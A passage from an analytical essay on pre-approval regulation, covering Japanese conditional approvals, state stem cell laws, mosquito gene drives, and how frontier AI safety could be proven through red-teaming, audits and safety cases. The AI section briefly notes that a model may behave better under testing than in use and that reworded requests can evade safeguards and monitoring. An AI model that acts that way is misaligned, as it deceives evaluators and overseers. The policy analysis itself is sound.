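| HeartSheet, muscle cells for heart failure, 2015 | 7 patients, no control group; heart function unchanged in 5 and worse in 2 | Ministry refused full approval in July 2024 |
| Stemirac, bone marrow cells for spinal injury, 2018 | 13 patients, no control group; 12 improved by at least one grade | Panel backed full approval in October 2026 |
| Collategene, gene therapy for blocked leg arteries, 2019 | Randomised trial with 40 patients analysed, and an uncontrolled study of 9 | Company withdrew its application; approval lapsed in June 2024 |
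| Delytact, modified virus for brain cancer, 2021 | Uncontrolled trial; 12 of the first 13 patients alive after a year | Still conditional in March 2026 |

Most of the trial figures come from *Japan's Conditional/Time‐Limited Early Approval System in Regenerative Medicine* (2025), by Hakariya, Ozaki and colleagues. They judge most of the approvals reasonable given the limited evidence, but single out HeartSheet because none of its seven patients had shown improved heart function.

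HeartSheet also shows how slowly proof can arrive after a product goes on sale. The ministry wanted data on 60 treated patients and 120 others within five years. *Review Mechanisms for Advanced Medical Therapies in Japan and Thailand* reports that the company had recruited fewer than ten halfway through that period. The ministry later gave it three more years. The final comparison of 49 treated patients with 102 controls found no benefit for survival or heart function, and by then HeartSheet had been on sale for nearly nine years. Treating those 49 people at 14.76 million yen (about $99,000) each would have cost around $4.9 million.

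Hakariya and colleagues accept that the final review worked, because the regulator refused a Japanese product that the government had wanted to succeed. They suggest that companies start the confirmatory trial before conditional approval, which would shorten the time an ineffective product stays on sale.

Stemirac's early result looked much better, but people often recover some function in the months after a spinal injury. If half of comparable patients would have improved by a grade anyway, the chance of at least 12 of 13 improving would be about 0.2%. If four-fifths would have, the chance would be about 23%. Without a control group, the trial couldn't distinguish between these possibilities. Five of the six patients with the most severe injuries improved, which is more striking because such patients usually recover least.

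The follow-up study did compare treated patients with untreated ones from outside the study. For the most severe neck injuries, it compared 27 treated patients with 54 untreated ones and counted those who improved by at least two grades. For less severe injuries, it compared 63 treated patients with 125 untreated ones and counted those who improved by at least one grade. Doctors did not assign patients to the groups at random, so differences in rehabilitation or general health could distort the results.

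Nipro, the manufacturer, applied for full approval in November 2025, and a ministry panel backed the application on 15 October 2026. The health minister said the treatment would be the first conditionally approved product to receive full approval. Neither the company nor the ministry had published the results when the panel decided, so outsiders could not yet judge whether the cells had worked.

Japan has kept using the system. In March 2026, it conditionally approved the first two products made from induced pluripotent stem cells, which are adult cells returned to an embryo-like state (塚崎, 2026, *〈iPS細胞製品が保険適用〉日本が再生医療を｢産業化｣するために不可欠なこと*). One treats Parkinson's disease and the other severe heart failure. The first patient to receive the Parkinson's treatment commercially had her transplant in early October and was back at work by the end of the month, according to News On Japan's *First Parkinson's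 Patient Receives iPS Cell Treatment at Kyoto University Hospital*. Five products still had conditional approval in March, with deadlines between 2028 and 2032. Of the three products that had reached a decision by October 2026, two had failed.

### Did other countries follow Japan?

Sipp and Sleeboom-Faulkner argued in *Science* in 2019 that one country's looser rules can lead other countries to loosen theirs. This danger differs from displacement because standards could fall everywhere even if no company moved.

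Their best evidence concerns Japan itself. South Korea approved three stem cell products in 2011 and 2012. In late 2012, an industry group told a Japanese cabinet committee that South Korea had recently approved five times as many cell products as Japan. A policy institute under the trade ministry also warned about regulatory differences. Japan changed its law the following year.

People in other countries then cited Japan in their own policy debates. A British expert group wrote in 2014 that Japan's new law put Britain at a competitive disadvantage. India's drug regulator cited the Japanese model in 2015 to justify its first conditional approval of a stem cell product, and California's stem cell agency called for similarly lenient American standards. In 2016, supporters of a bill in Congress complained that Europe and Japan had overtaken the United States. Joint ventures also began asking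 to run trials in Japan, which suggests its rules attracted some work.

These examples show that officials and lobbyists watch foreign rules. They are weaker evidence that Japan caused the changes that followed, because people who already want looser rules will cite whichever country helps their case. The American bill failed, although Congress soon created a faster FDA programme for promising cell therapies. Some influence also ran from the United States to Japan. The Heartland Institute, an American free-market group, had proposed allowing drug sales during mid-stage trials, and a Japanese ally lobbied for the plan in Tokyo before Japan changed its law.

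The loosening has been uneven. In September 2026, India's government told doctors that stem cell therapy is permitted as routine care only for conditions on an approved list, according to IANS's *Govt issues advisory to regulate stem cell therapy* (2026). Japan issued its first detailed guidance on conditional approval in March 2024 and turned down HeartSheet that July. Competition probably helped produce Japan's law and gave campaigners elsewhere a useful example, but the evidence does not show standards falling steadily from one country to the next.

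### American states make their own exceptions

In the United States, several states have passed laws that let doctors use stem cells without FDA approval. Utah did so in 2024, and Florida's law took effect in July 2025. K2 Radio also lists Texas and Montana as moving in this direction.

Florida lets doctors use unapproved stem cells for orthopaedics, wound care and pain management. Florida Statutes' *Stem cell therapy* (2025) requires the cells to come from an accredited facility registered with the FDA. Doctors must state in their advertisements that the FDA has not approved the treatment, and patients must sign a consent form. These conditions may reduce contamination and deception, but they do not require evidence that the treatment works.

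Wyoming's law, in force since July 2026, covers only a patient's own cells, which laboratories may multiply before treatment, as Celltex did. Its sponsor, Senator Eric Barlow, argued that a person's own cell is not a drug and that the FDA was approving treatments too slowly. An ethics board must approve doctors' consent agreements, and the state medical board may not discipline doctors solely for providing the therapy if they follow medical standards of care. In *Wyoming stem cell bill is latest risky, anti-FDA state legislation* (2026), Knoepfler objects that some ethics boards will approve questionable clinics.

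State permission does not remove the federal requirement, because federal law overrides state law, so the outcome depends on whether the FDA enforces it. The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) said it was unclear whether or how the agency would enforce its rules against treatments in Florida. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, has accused the FDA of suppressing stem cells and says he received unproven ones himself in Antigua. Yet the FDA was still enforcing its rules in August 2026, when it sent an Arizona business a warning letter, *R3 Medical Companies* (2026), over unapproved umbilical cord products. By acting against suppliers, the FDA could affect clinics in permissive states without bringing a case against each doctor.

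Supporters of looser rules say seriously ill patients can't wait for trials. Beth Blackwell, who has had multiple sclerosis for 20 years, told Wyoming legislators that the usual medication does not work for her and that she wanted to decide for herself. Someone in her position may reasonably accept a risk that a healthier person would refuse, and a long trial may finish too late to help her. But the treatment is no more likely to work because she needs it, and she may give up money, time or other care without benefiting.

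The argument fits Japan's spinal injury patients better than most customers under Florida's law, since doctors already have other treatments for sore joints and chronic pain. A reader of Knoepfler's blog added that these laws let clinics start selling before companies that spend years raising money and running trials, a concern Knoepfler shares. Japan at least requires companies to report what happened to their patients, and regulators then decide whether the treatment can stay on the market. Florida's law does not require doctors to report results, so clinics there could give thousands of treatments without anyone learning whether they work.

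## Genetically modified mosquitoes and gene drives

Modified mosquitoes can carry a risk into a country that never agreed to it, while a patient who travels for an unproven stem cell treatment bears most of the risk themselves. The genetic changes in the modified mosquitoes released so far should disappear once releases stop, whereas a gene drive is a genetic change designed to spread through a wild population.

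### How a gene drive spreads

Mosquitoes have two copies of most genes and pass on one of them at random. If only one copy carries a modification, about half of the offspring inherit it. A gene drive raises that share. In the usual design, the drive contains the editing tool CRISPR, which cuts the matching place on the other chromosome in the cells that make eggs or sperm. The cell repairs the cut by copying the drive into it, so nearly every egg or sperm carries the drive. *Decoding Life* (2026), an article on the genetics teaching blog GeneBites, gives an inheritance rate of more than 90%.

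Suppose that a share q of the gene copies in a population carry the modification, that mosquitoes mate at random, and that the modification neither helps nor harms them. Mosquitoes with two modified copies always pass it on, and those with one copy pass it on with probability d. The share in the next generation is then:

q² + 2q(1 − q) × d

If d is 50%, this equals q, so the share never changes. If d is 95%, the share climbs quickly:

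| Generation | Share at 50% inheritance | Share at 95% inheritance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 1% | 3.6% |
| 4 | 1% | 12% |
| 6 | 1% | 37% |
| 8 | 1% | 80% |
| 10 | 1% | 99% |

A drive can also spread a trait that harms the mosquito. If carriers leave 20% fewer offspring than other mosquitoes, an ordinary modification becomes about 20% rarer each generation. A drive that carriers pass to 95% of their offspring becomes about 52% more common each generation while it is rare, because 2 × 0.95 × 0.8 = 1.52. Scientists could therefore use a drive to make mosquitoes less fertile until the population collapses, or to stop them from carrying the malaria parasite.

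By the same arithmetic, a border gives little protection. If a few stray carriers cross into a neighbouring country and the gene starts there at one copy in 10,000, a hundredth of the share in the example, it takes only about seven more generations to spread. Some strays will die without breeding, but more can follow.

Mosquitoes carrying a gene drive may spread even from an island. *Aedes aegypti*, the mosquito that carries dengue, usually flies only about 200 metres, but boats carry it much farther. According to *Risk analysis* (2009), a safety document for the first outdoor trial of modified mosquitoes, Grand Cayman eliminated the species in 1971, but it arrived again in 1973, 1980 and several times in the 1990s, and has been there continuously since 2002. A country that bans the release and sale of gene-drive mosquitoes could therefore still end up with them.

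### Mosquitoes designed to die out

Oxitec, a company spun out of Oxford University, took the opposite approach. Its first commercial strain of *Aedes aegypti*, OX513A, carries a gene for a protein that builds up to a lethal level unless the insect gets the antibiotic tetracycline. Breeders supply the antibiotic in the laboratory, then release males, which do not bite, to mate with wild females. The offspring die before adulthood, and the wild population shrinks for as long as the company keeps releasing males.

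Reeves, Denton and colleagues (2012), in *Scientific Standards and the Regulation of Genetically Modified Insects*, accepted that insects like these belong in the class of lowest environmental concern, but wanted experiments on whether wild mosquitoes could evolve resistance to the lethal gene. Resistance becomes more likely when a long programme produces billions of modified eggs. Oxitec later developed a version that kills only daughters, while sons survive and pass the gene on at the ordinary rate, so it lasts for some generations before fading.

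### Oxitec's releases

The first release took place on the Caribbean island of Grand Cayman in late 2009. The Cayman Islands, a British territory, had only a draft law on modified organisms. They had not joined the Cartagena Protocol, the main treaty on moving such organisms between countries, although Britain had encouraged them to. The government's Mosquito Research and Control Unit ran the trial and said it had reviewed the risks as if the draft were already law. The review was probably short, since the risk analysis is dated October 2009 and Oxitec began exporting eggs on 4 November.

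In *GM mosquito wild release takes campaigners by surprise* (2010), a SciDev.Net news report, officials said there had been a newspaper article and a public consultation on the island. Reeves and colleagues found no regulatory documents published before the release. The risk analysis became public only in January 2011, after questions in the British Parliament, and still contained drafting notes. Most of the world learned of the trial in November 2010. By then, the mosquito unit had released about three million more males, and the wild population in a 16-hectare area had fallen by roughly 80%.

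Later results on the island were less clear. When a wider programme began in 2016, Oxitec predicted a massive drop in mosquitoes and thought elimination possible, according to Medical Xpress (2016). Emails released two years later showed that scientists in the Cayman mosquito unit disputed the results Oxitec was reporting, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *Cayman Island government scientists dispute Oxitec's claim* (2018). Oxitec says it was invited back for more releases in 2018 and 2019.

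Malaysia passed a Biosafety Act in 2007. *Open Field Release of Genetically Engineered Sterile Male Aedes aegypti in Malaysia*, the scientific report on the trial, lists three committees that examined the plan before the National Biosafety Board approved it on 5 October 2010. The law also required an extensive public information programme. *Building Better Environmental Risk Assessments* adds that the study's schedule called for a decision in under 180 days. The plan was to release about 6,000 modified males and 6,000 ordinary ones in an uninhabited area. The trial compared how far the two kinds flew and how long they lived, so it could not show whether releases reduce a wild population.

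Brazil's national biosafety commission approved the import of the strain in 2009, then a breeding facility, and in 2010 it approved releases at five sites in the state of Bahia. *Suppression of a Field Population of Aedes aegypti in Brazil* describes a public campaign that included radio, carnival parades and door-to-door visits. Releases began in early 2011. In a later trial, which started in Piracicaba in 2016, the company released about seven million mosquitoes over two years and achieved 81% suppression, according to *Post-release monitoring pathway for the deployment of gene drive-modified mosquitoes*.

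Florida took the longest. Officials in the Keys became interested in the modified mosquitoes after a dengue outbreak in 2009 and 2010. Ernst, Haenchen and colleagues found in *Awareness and Support of Release of Genetically Modified “Sterile” Mosquitoes* (2015) that only half of Key West's residents had heard of the plan to release them, and only half of those supported it. Public meetings became so heated that mosquito officials asked for police protection in April 2016.

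The FDA published a preliminary finding that year that the mosquitoes would not significantly harm health or the environment. The Environmental Protection Agency then took over the review and in 2020 permitted a trial of the version in which only the female offspring die. Releases began in 2021, more than a decade after the outbreak. Oxitec reported in 2022 that the female offspring had died as intended, but the trial was too small to show whether the wild population fell.

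### Why Grand Cayman came first

Scientific American's *The Wipeout Gene* charges that Oxitec "took advantage of the minimal regulations" on Grand Cayman. The campaign group GeneWatch accused British scientists of using an overseas territory as a private laboratory, according to Cayman News Service's *Cayman mosquito release was act of “colonialism”*.

Oxitec had wanted to start in Malaysia. Cayman News Service's *Mosquito boss says GM project is safe* reports that regulatory problems and criticism from campaigners delayed the Malaysian trial, which allowed the Cayman Islands to go first. The island also had a growing problem with the mosquito that spreads dengue, a government unit able to run the trial and a record of eliminating the species. Luke Alphey, Oxitec's research director, denied any secrecy and said the company had made no special effort to publicise the trial abroad.

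The company also applied in Malaysia and Brazil, so it was not looking only for weak rules. But the first release probably took place on Grand Cayman because the island had no law covering it. Malaysia, which had strict rules, held its own trial about a year later. By then, about three million modified mosquitoes had flown near people's homes on Grand Cayman, while Malaysia started with a few thousand in a forest.

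Having a law did not guarantee openness, either. Reeves and colleagues criticise Malaysia for not publishing the permit application, although they praise its efforts to involve the public. The United States had approved 14 field trials of a modified cotton moth since 2001 but had published only two of the permit applications. When one of the researchers requested the records of another trial, the government took 23 months to respond, whereas it took about two months to approve most such permits.

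There is no good evidence that the Cayman trial harmed anyone, but its quiet start may have damaged public trust. The Dutch insect scientist Bart Knols warned in Science's *GM mosquito trial strains ties in Gates-funded project* that it could trigger a backlash. John Marshall of Imperial College London defended the company, saying that the trial was a national matter because the mosquitoes would not spread to other countries. That defence would not work for a gene drive.

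### Target Malaria in Burkina Faso

Target Malaria, a research consortium led by Imperial College London, formed in 2012 to develop modified mosquitoes against malaria. The Gates Foundation and Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, provide its core funding. The consortium planned to work towards a gene drive in stages, so that scientists, regulators and villagers could first gain experience with mosquitoes that would not persist.

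The first stage, a small release of sterile males in Burkina Faso in 2019, was the first release of modified mosquitoes in Africa. Dialogue Earth's *Uganda weighs a radical malaria fix* reports that it ended without visible ecological harm, though critics called it "medical colonialism". The second stage used fertile males whose offspring are almost all male. Fewer females would mean fewer bites, but without a gene drive the change should gradually fade.

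Target Malaria says Burkina Faso's biosafety agency approved the second release on 11 July 2025. The environmental agency gave a favourable opinion four days later, and an ethics committee and the villages involved also agreed. On 11 August, the team released about 16,000 mosquitoes near the village of Souroukoudingan. A week later, the authorities told it to stop, and on 22 August the research ministry, which oversees the biosafety agency, announced that it had ended the whole project.

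The government sealed the laboratories and sprayed the release area with insecticide. It acted so soon after the release that monitoring could hardly have revealed much about the mosquitoes' effects. Politics probably influenced the decision more than monitoring results did. AFP's *Burkina stops Gates Foundation's anti-malaria campaign* (2025) describes the project as the latest foreign-backed organisation to come under pressure from the country's military rulers. False rumours had also spread that the mosquitoes carried disease and would sterilise people.

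Some opponents objected on grounds other than rumours. CVAB (2025), a coalition of Burkinabe civil society groups, said the decision protected the country's scientific sovereignty and called for proven methods against malaria. The African Centre for Biodiversity, which published the coalition's statement, alleged that regulators lacked capacity and that the project had used intimidation to obtain consent. Target Malaria says it built trust with the villages over 13 years. Neither organisation is independent enough for its account to establish how freely people agreed.

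### Other African projects

Uganda is now Target Malaria's most advanced African site. According to Target Malaria, regulators there began approving laboratory work in October 2022, and in May 2024 the team imported the strain that produces mostly males. The insects remain in a laboratory in Entebbe. The magazine Think Global Health reported in August 2026 that the project had no outdoor releases planned in Uganda, which lacks a comprehensive biosafety law. Athman (2026) reports in *Can gene drive technology help Uganda defeat malaria?* that Jonathan Kayondo, who leads the Ugandan team, still hopes for a gene-drive field trial in a country like Uganda by 2030.

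In Tanzania, a separate programme called Transmission Zero has made mosquitoes that resist malaria and could work with a gene drive. Dunning's *Mosquito modification programme aiming to eliminate malaria receives US$15m* explains that the scientists keep the drive and the malaria-blocking change in separate strains. They plan to test the malaria-blocking change outdoors first, perhaps from 2027. If it causes problems, it should die out, because it shortens the mosquitoes' lives and has no drive to spread it.

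The University of California Malaria Initiative is working with Equatorial Guinea, which is considering modified mosquitoes as part of its plan to eliminate malaria. The UC Davis Vector Genetics Lab's *Launching a New Field Site* reports that the initiative's researchers first visited the island of Annobón in March 2026 to collect mosquitoes. Annobón's isolation would make it easier to study a small population and harder, though not impossible, for a gene drive to spread beyond the island. As with Grand Cayman, researchers can have scientific reasons for choosing an island, whatever its laws.

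### Is Africa a testing ground?

Target Malaria's *Inside the science* (2026) states that all the consortium's gene-drive studies take place in contained laboratories in Europe and the United States. Any field trial would probably be in Africa. This division of work resembles displacement, and critics see it as wealthy foreigners experimenting on poor villages.

But strict European or American rules did not create it. The mosquitoes that cause most malaria deaths live in Africa, so a trial in England could not show whether a gene drive stops the disease. The World Health Organization (WHO) estimates that malaria killed 610,000 people in 2024 and that Africa bears about 95% of the burden. Burkina Faso alone had an estimated 16,146 deaths in 2023, according to Target Malaria (2025). If the technology works, Africans would also benefit most, unlike volunteers who test a drug they cannot afford.

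Supporters add that African scientists help to develop the mosquitoes and African regulators decide whether to release them. Burkina Faso's government proved that it could refuse, but it overrode its own regulators and the villages that had reportedly agreed. Its refusal therefore does not show that villagers had much say.

Consent is a harder problem because villagers cannot opt out of a nearby mosquito release the way a patient can refuse a trial drug. Local leaders often decide for a whole village, and some campaigners doubt that any meeting can explain the long-term effects of a gene drive well enough. *Africa Doesn't Need Genetically Modified Mosquitoes*, an opinion article in Scientific American, also points to distrust left by past unethical medical trials and asks why African countries could not eliminate malaria by conventional means, as Sri Lanka did.

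Conventional methods have prevented an estimated 14 million malaria deaths worldwide since 2000, but mosquitoes are becoming resistant to insecticides and funding is far below what WHO says is needed. Research on new methods is therefore reasonable, though this doesn't prove that a gene drive is the right one. Think Global Health proposes that independent African-led groups run the trials, while developers supply mosquitoes and data but don't judge the results. This would answer part of the criticism, because Target Malaria currently develops the technology, seeks permission to test it and explains it to the public.

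### International rules

In 2018, member countries of the Convention on Biological Diversity, which the United States has never joined, rejected a moratorium on gene drives. They agreed instead that governments should consider a release, including an experimental one, only after a case-by-case risk assessment and with measures in place to manage the risks. Where appropriate, developers should also seek the consent or involvement of local and indigenous communities that might be affected. The decision leaves national governments to judge whether a project meets these conditions.

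The convention's members rejected a moratorium again in 2022, according to Live in the Future, a technology website. In October 2025, members of the International Union for Conservation of Nature, which include governments and conservation groups, narrowly voted down a moratorium on releasing genetically engineered wild species and adopted a policy that favours judging each case separately. Neither measure could bind governments, but funders and regulators pay attention to the organisation's advice.

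The Cartagena Protocol, with 173 countries and the European Union as parties, requires consent before someone exports a living modified organism for release in another country. This rule doesn't cover mosquitoes that fly across a border on their own. If a government learns that a release may spread abroad and probably cause significant harm there, the protocol requires it to notify and consult the affected countries, but they can't veto the release. If Uganda approved a gene drive that later reached Kenya, Kenya's own approval process would come too late to keep it out.

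Strict national rules on gene drives give a country little protection if the release moves to a laxer neighbour, because the modified organism can cross the border. The strict country needs an agreement with that neighbour before any release, and loosening its own law would not secure one.

### Why nobody has released a gene drive

As of early December 2026, nobody was known to have released an engineered gene drive outdoors. The blogger Tomas Pueyo argues in *Weapons of Mosquito Destruction* (2026) that humanity could already eradicate malaria mosquitoes if it chose to. Gene drives have wiped out mosquito populations in laboratory cages and large indoor enclosures, often quickly.

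Gene drives are harder to use in wild populations, which are genetically diverse and may include mosquitoes with mutations that stop CRISPR from cutting. If the drive harms mosquitoes, those mutants will leave more offspring and could halt its spread. Several mosquito species transmit malaria in Africa, so a drive against one may do little where another is common. The Tanzanian mosquitoes need a second strain to supply the cutting enzyme, so they could not spread on their own if someone released them today.

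Part of the wait came from caution, as Target Malaria and Transmission Zero chose to test mosquitoes without a drive first because nobody can take back a released drive that goes wrong. Burkina Faso's decision added a political delay, and Uganda's unfinished law may add another. But slow approval cannot be the main reason that no drive was in use by 2026, because developers still had no finished product with the field data to support an application.

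There is no reliable estimate of the lives lost to delay. If a working drive cut African malaria deaths by 20%, each year of delay would mean about 116,000 more deaths. If the drive had only a one-in-four chance of working that well, the expected loss would be about 29,000 lives a year. As with golden rice, the count should start only from the date when a working version would have been ready, and nobody knows that date yet for gene drives.

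## What proof of AI safety before deployment would require

A regulator can ask a gene-drive developer fairly specific questions, such as how fast the drive spreads and whether wild mosquitoes resist it. Such questions are harder to write for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, because the same model may write software, give medical advice and work for hours on someone's computer. Before a law can make developers prove that a model is safe, somebody has to decide which harms count, how unlikely they must be and what evidence would show that.

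Evidence that a model is safe could come from tests of what it can do, outside audits, a written argument called a safety case, or a mathematical guarantee, though none of these works quite like a drug trial.

### What a drug trial measures

A drug trial counts a defined outcome, such as heart attacks within a year, in a sample of patients who resemble the drug's future users. If the drug injures a share p of patients, the chance that a trial of n patients produces no injuries is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So if none of 3,000 patients develops liver failure, the true rate is unlikely to be above one in 1,000.

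Suppose testers send an AI model 10,000 dangerous requests and it refuses every one. By the same formula, its failure rate is probably below 3 in 10,000. If the public later sends ten million such requests, up to 3,000 harmful answers would still be consistent with the test.

Even that is too optimistic, because the formula assumes the test requests are a random sample of the real ones. People who want harmful help will reword a request until it works and then share the wording, which is likely to work on every copy of the model.

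Carpenter and Ezell (2024) write in *An FDA for AI?* that drug regulators know most of the injuries to look for. Researchers have studied liver damage from drugs for decades, and can measure it and predict how it will progress. Frontier AI has no comparable list of harms, and nobody can assign a probability to a kind of accident that has never happened or that nobody has imagined.

### Tests of dangerous capabilities

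To test for dangerous capabilities, evaluators give the model tasks that stand in for a real harm, such as breaking into a practice network or correcting mistakes in a plan to grow a pathogen. A model that succeeds has the ability, but one that fails may have been given poor prompts or too few tools. A careful evaluator therefore uses good tools, many attempts and a version of the model trained not to refuse. Carpenter and Ezell point out that later training, or software that lets a model take actions, can change its risks after the test.

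A model that still fails at a dangerous task in testing probably can't do it, which is a fairly good argument for releasing the model. That argument no longer holds once models improve enough to succeed. In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had powerful hacking abilities, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The developer of such a model has to show instead that its safeguards will stop people from misusing those abilities and that the model will not misuse them on its own.

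Developers test safeguards through red-teaming, in which people attack the model to find its weaknesses. Carpenter and Ezell compare this to the stress tests that regulators run on banks. Stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis did not include a severe enough fall in house prices, and red teams can likewise miss whatever nobody thought to try. The test questions may also have been in the model's training data, or the model may behave better during testing than in use.

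Researchers can supplement these tests by examining the model's internal workings or watching it in a realistic but closed environment. Each method may catch problems that another misses, but researchers have no agreed formula for converting the results into a probability of serious harm.

### Outside audits

An auditor can check whether a developer ran the tests it described, reported the bad results and followed its own safety rules. Carpenter and Ezell describe developers' records as inconsistent and incomplete, and suspect that some companies do not record the details of internal tests at all. An audit would help with these problems, but an honest developer could still pass it with tests too weak to show that its system is safe.

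Audits also need many trained people. American government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and banks report hundreds or thousands of figures every quarter. Nothing similar exists for AI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a plan for approval before release and notes that it relies on private assessors, an industry that would have to be created from scratch. The institute suggests that government assessors might be faster and more independent, since there are only about five leading developers. A shortage of assessors could cause long queues, as it did for medical devices in the EU.

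### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. British regulators have long required safety cases for nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms. The developer starts with a claim, breaks it into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each, so a reviewer can look for the weakest part.

For example, a developer might claim that its model, offered only through its own website, will not significantly help anyone make a biological weapon. It could support this by showing that the model lacks the necessary knowledge. If the model has that knowledge, the developer would need to show that its safeguards withstand attempts to bypass them, that its staff notice repeated attempts, and that nobody can steal the model and remove the safeguards.

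Joshua Clymer and colleagues, in *Safety Cases* (2024), sort arguments that an AI system is safe into four kinds. The first is that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, the second is that outside controls would prevent it from causing one, and the third is that it is trustworthy even though it could. The fourth applies to much more powerful systems, for which people might have to rely on the judgement of AI advisers that they have reason to trust.

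The parts of a safety argument can fail together. Suppose a model's safeguards stop 99% of dangerous requests and monitoring catches 90% of the rest. If the two fail independently, one dangerous request in 1,000 gets through. But if the wording that defeats the safeguards also gets past the monitoring, as many as one in 100 could.

A safety case can address harms that have never occurred, which a trial cannot. Each safety case also applies to a particular use, so an argument that depends on monitoring would not cover an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. But the developer writes the case, and reviewers may not notice a danger that it leaves out. A drug trial measures an outcome chosen in advance, and the results can contradict the claims of the company that paid for it. A safety case needs reviewers with enough access and skill to find where the developer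 is wrong.

### Mathematical guarantees

Engineers can already prove that some computer programs will never enter a forbidden state, whatever input they receive. David Dalrymple and colleagues, in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), propose extending this approach to AI. Their method needs a mathematical model of how the system affects the world, a precise statement of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system will have only those effects.

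A mathematical proof of safety would cover every situation its model includes, whereas a trial covers only a sample, but the proof would be only as good as that model. Someone could plausibly write down what a power grid controller must never do. Defining mathematically what it means for a chatbot not to help a fraudster is much harder, because that depends on how someone uses its answers. Better tools for finding proofs would not solve this problem of definition. For now, guarantees suit narrow systems and pieces of software better than general-purpose AI models.

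### When drug-style approval works

Carpenter and Ezell explain that drug companies test more, and more carefully, because the regulator can reject their drugs. The companies also have a reason to stay on good terms with the regulator, since new drugs earn more than old ones and their future profits depend on further approvals. AI developers release new models far more often than drug companies launch drugs, so they should feel this pressure at least as strongly.

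The system depends on conditions that drug regulators can mostly take for granted:

| What the regulator needs | Drugs | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| A clearly defined product | A molecule | A model that developers and customers can retrain or connect to new tools |
| Known companies | Firms that register trials and claim patents | A few large developers, plus many firms that adapt their models |
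| Tests that measure the main risks | Trials that count known injuries | Partial tests, with some harms still unimagined |
| Knowledge that testing took place | Hospitals, ethics boards and statisticians are involved | Developers test largely in private |
| A way to find unapproved products | Insurers and doctors avoid them | Large training runs need visible data centres, but modified models are harder to trace |

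Defining the product may cause the most trouble in practice. Requiring a new approval for every small change would soon overwhelm the regulator, but requiring none would let a developer win approval for a cautious version and then make it much more capable. A law would have to specify how large a change counts as a new model, and Carpenter and Ezell find no clear measure of risk for setting that threshold.

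Unlike a rejected drug, a rejected AI model could also do harm without being released, because someone could steal the file and run it. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether approval should come earlier, before a large training run or before certain changes to a trained model. The rule would then regulate development itself rather than access to the market.

They do not conclude that approval is impossible for AI. Today's standards for drug trials developed over time, along with pharmacology and cancer research. The drug system also still has gaps. By 2013, companies had completed only 26 of the 85 follow-up studies they had promised for drugs approved in 2008.

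### The case for copying it

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, supported FDA-style oversight in *Safe before sale* (2023), by Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop. Stein and Dunlop argued that developers should have to prove that their models are safe, with checks at several stages and monitoring after release. The developer knows most about the model and can best afford to test it. If the public had to prove danger instead, it would need information that only the developer has.

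In *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), the AI Now Institute, an American research group, emphasised a different benefit of drug approval, which is that it forces companies to produce information that would otherwise not exist. Heart stents show how valuable this can be, since doctors learned from trials that the FDA required and almost nothing from everyday use.

Stent trials were informative because doctors agreed on what a good stent should do. A mandatory AI test could produce a lot of documentation but little evidence about the harms people fear most, and the next model might make it obsolete within months. A government could also require developers to test their models and publish the results without deciding whether each model may be released.

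Carpenter and Ezell's account of drug regulation partly answers the last point. The FDA can insist on good tests because it needs the results to make a decision, and a company takes more care over a test that could block its product. Requiring only disclosure would probably produce more evidence than companies publish now, but less reliable evidence than an approval rule would. The argument for requiring approval is strongest for harms that evaluators can already test for, such as help with hacking, and weakest for harms that nobody can yet measure.

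### The case against an "FDA for AI"

In 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, said the government might require advanced models to be "proven safe" before release, as drugs are. The technology industry and other White House officials resisted the idea, according to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, in the newsletter Out of Control, sets out the objections.

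The essay mainly argues that officials get blamed when a product they approved hurts someone, but hardly anyone notices the people who die while a good product awaits approval. Its example is beta blockers, a class of heart drugs. It says their late approval in the United States led to thousands of deaths a year. The essay dates the approval of propranolol for angina five years later than it happened, but American regulators did keep useful drugs from patients for years.

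The essay argues that people could lose more from a delayed AI model than from a delayed drug, because they would use the model for medicine, security, research and almost everything else. It says a drug takes 10 to 15 years to develop, while AI models are often replaced within 10 to 15 months.

That comparison mixes development with regulation. The longer figure is counted from the drug's discovery and includes years of laboratory work that a company would need to do even without a regulator. A proof rule also does not have to mean long reviews, since the FDA later cut its delays while keeping the rule. People can go on using the previous AI model until a new one is approved, so delay deprives them only of the new model's improvements. Those may matter a lot to a scientist and not at all to someone who wants an email rewritten.

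The essay also warns that approval would favour large companies, which can pay lawyers and survive a delay. This happened with drugs after 1962. A rule limited to the most capable models would spare most small companies at first. Carpenter and Ezell see reasons to think a few large firms will dominate frontier development, but they note that cheaper training methods and later modifications could let many smaller organisations take part. Those organisations would probably have fewer resources for testing and reporting.

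A final objection concerns free speech. The essay compares licensing a model to making a newspaper get permission before it prints, which American courts rarely allow. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether a model's trained parameters count as speech, but recommends that any licensing system include free-speech protections.

Out of Control accepts voluntary testing, common standards and early access for people who defend computer networks, so it disagrees with supporters of approval mostly about what to do when the tests are inconclusive. Critics of approval would release the model because most uses are harmless and the benefits are widespread, while supporters would hold it back because some accidents could hurt many people who never chose to use it.

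### American and European law in December 2026

The United States has no law that requires a developer to prove a frontier model safe before release. Executive Order 14409, from June 2026, invites companies to submit unreleased models for assessment up to 30 days before giving them to trusted partners, according to the Federation of American Scientists. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, the legal website Lawfare reported. By its own terms, the order creates no mandatory licence.

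Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw Mythos and another model, Fable. Anthropic restored access on 1 July. At the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners on 26 June. The administration has since cleared a wider launch, according to a news report of 8 July.

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, says this is effectively a licensing system. The blog post *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* takes much the same view of the order itself. The government finished the details of its framework in August but did not publish them. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) notes that outsiders do not know which models the framework covers. Adam Conner also wrote the think tank's article, so his two pieces are not independent assessments.

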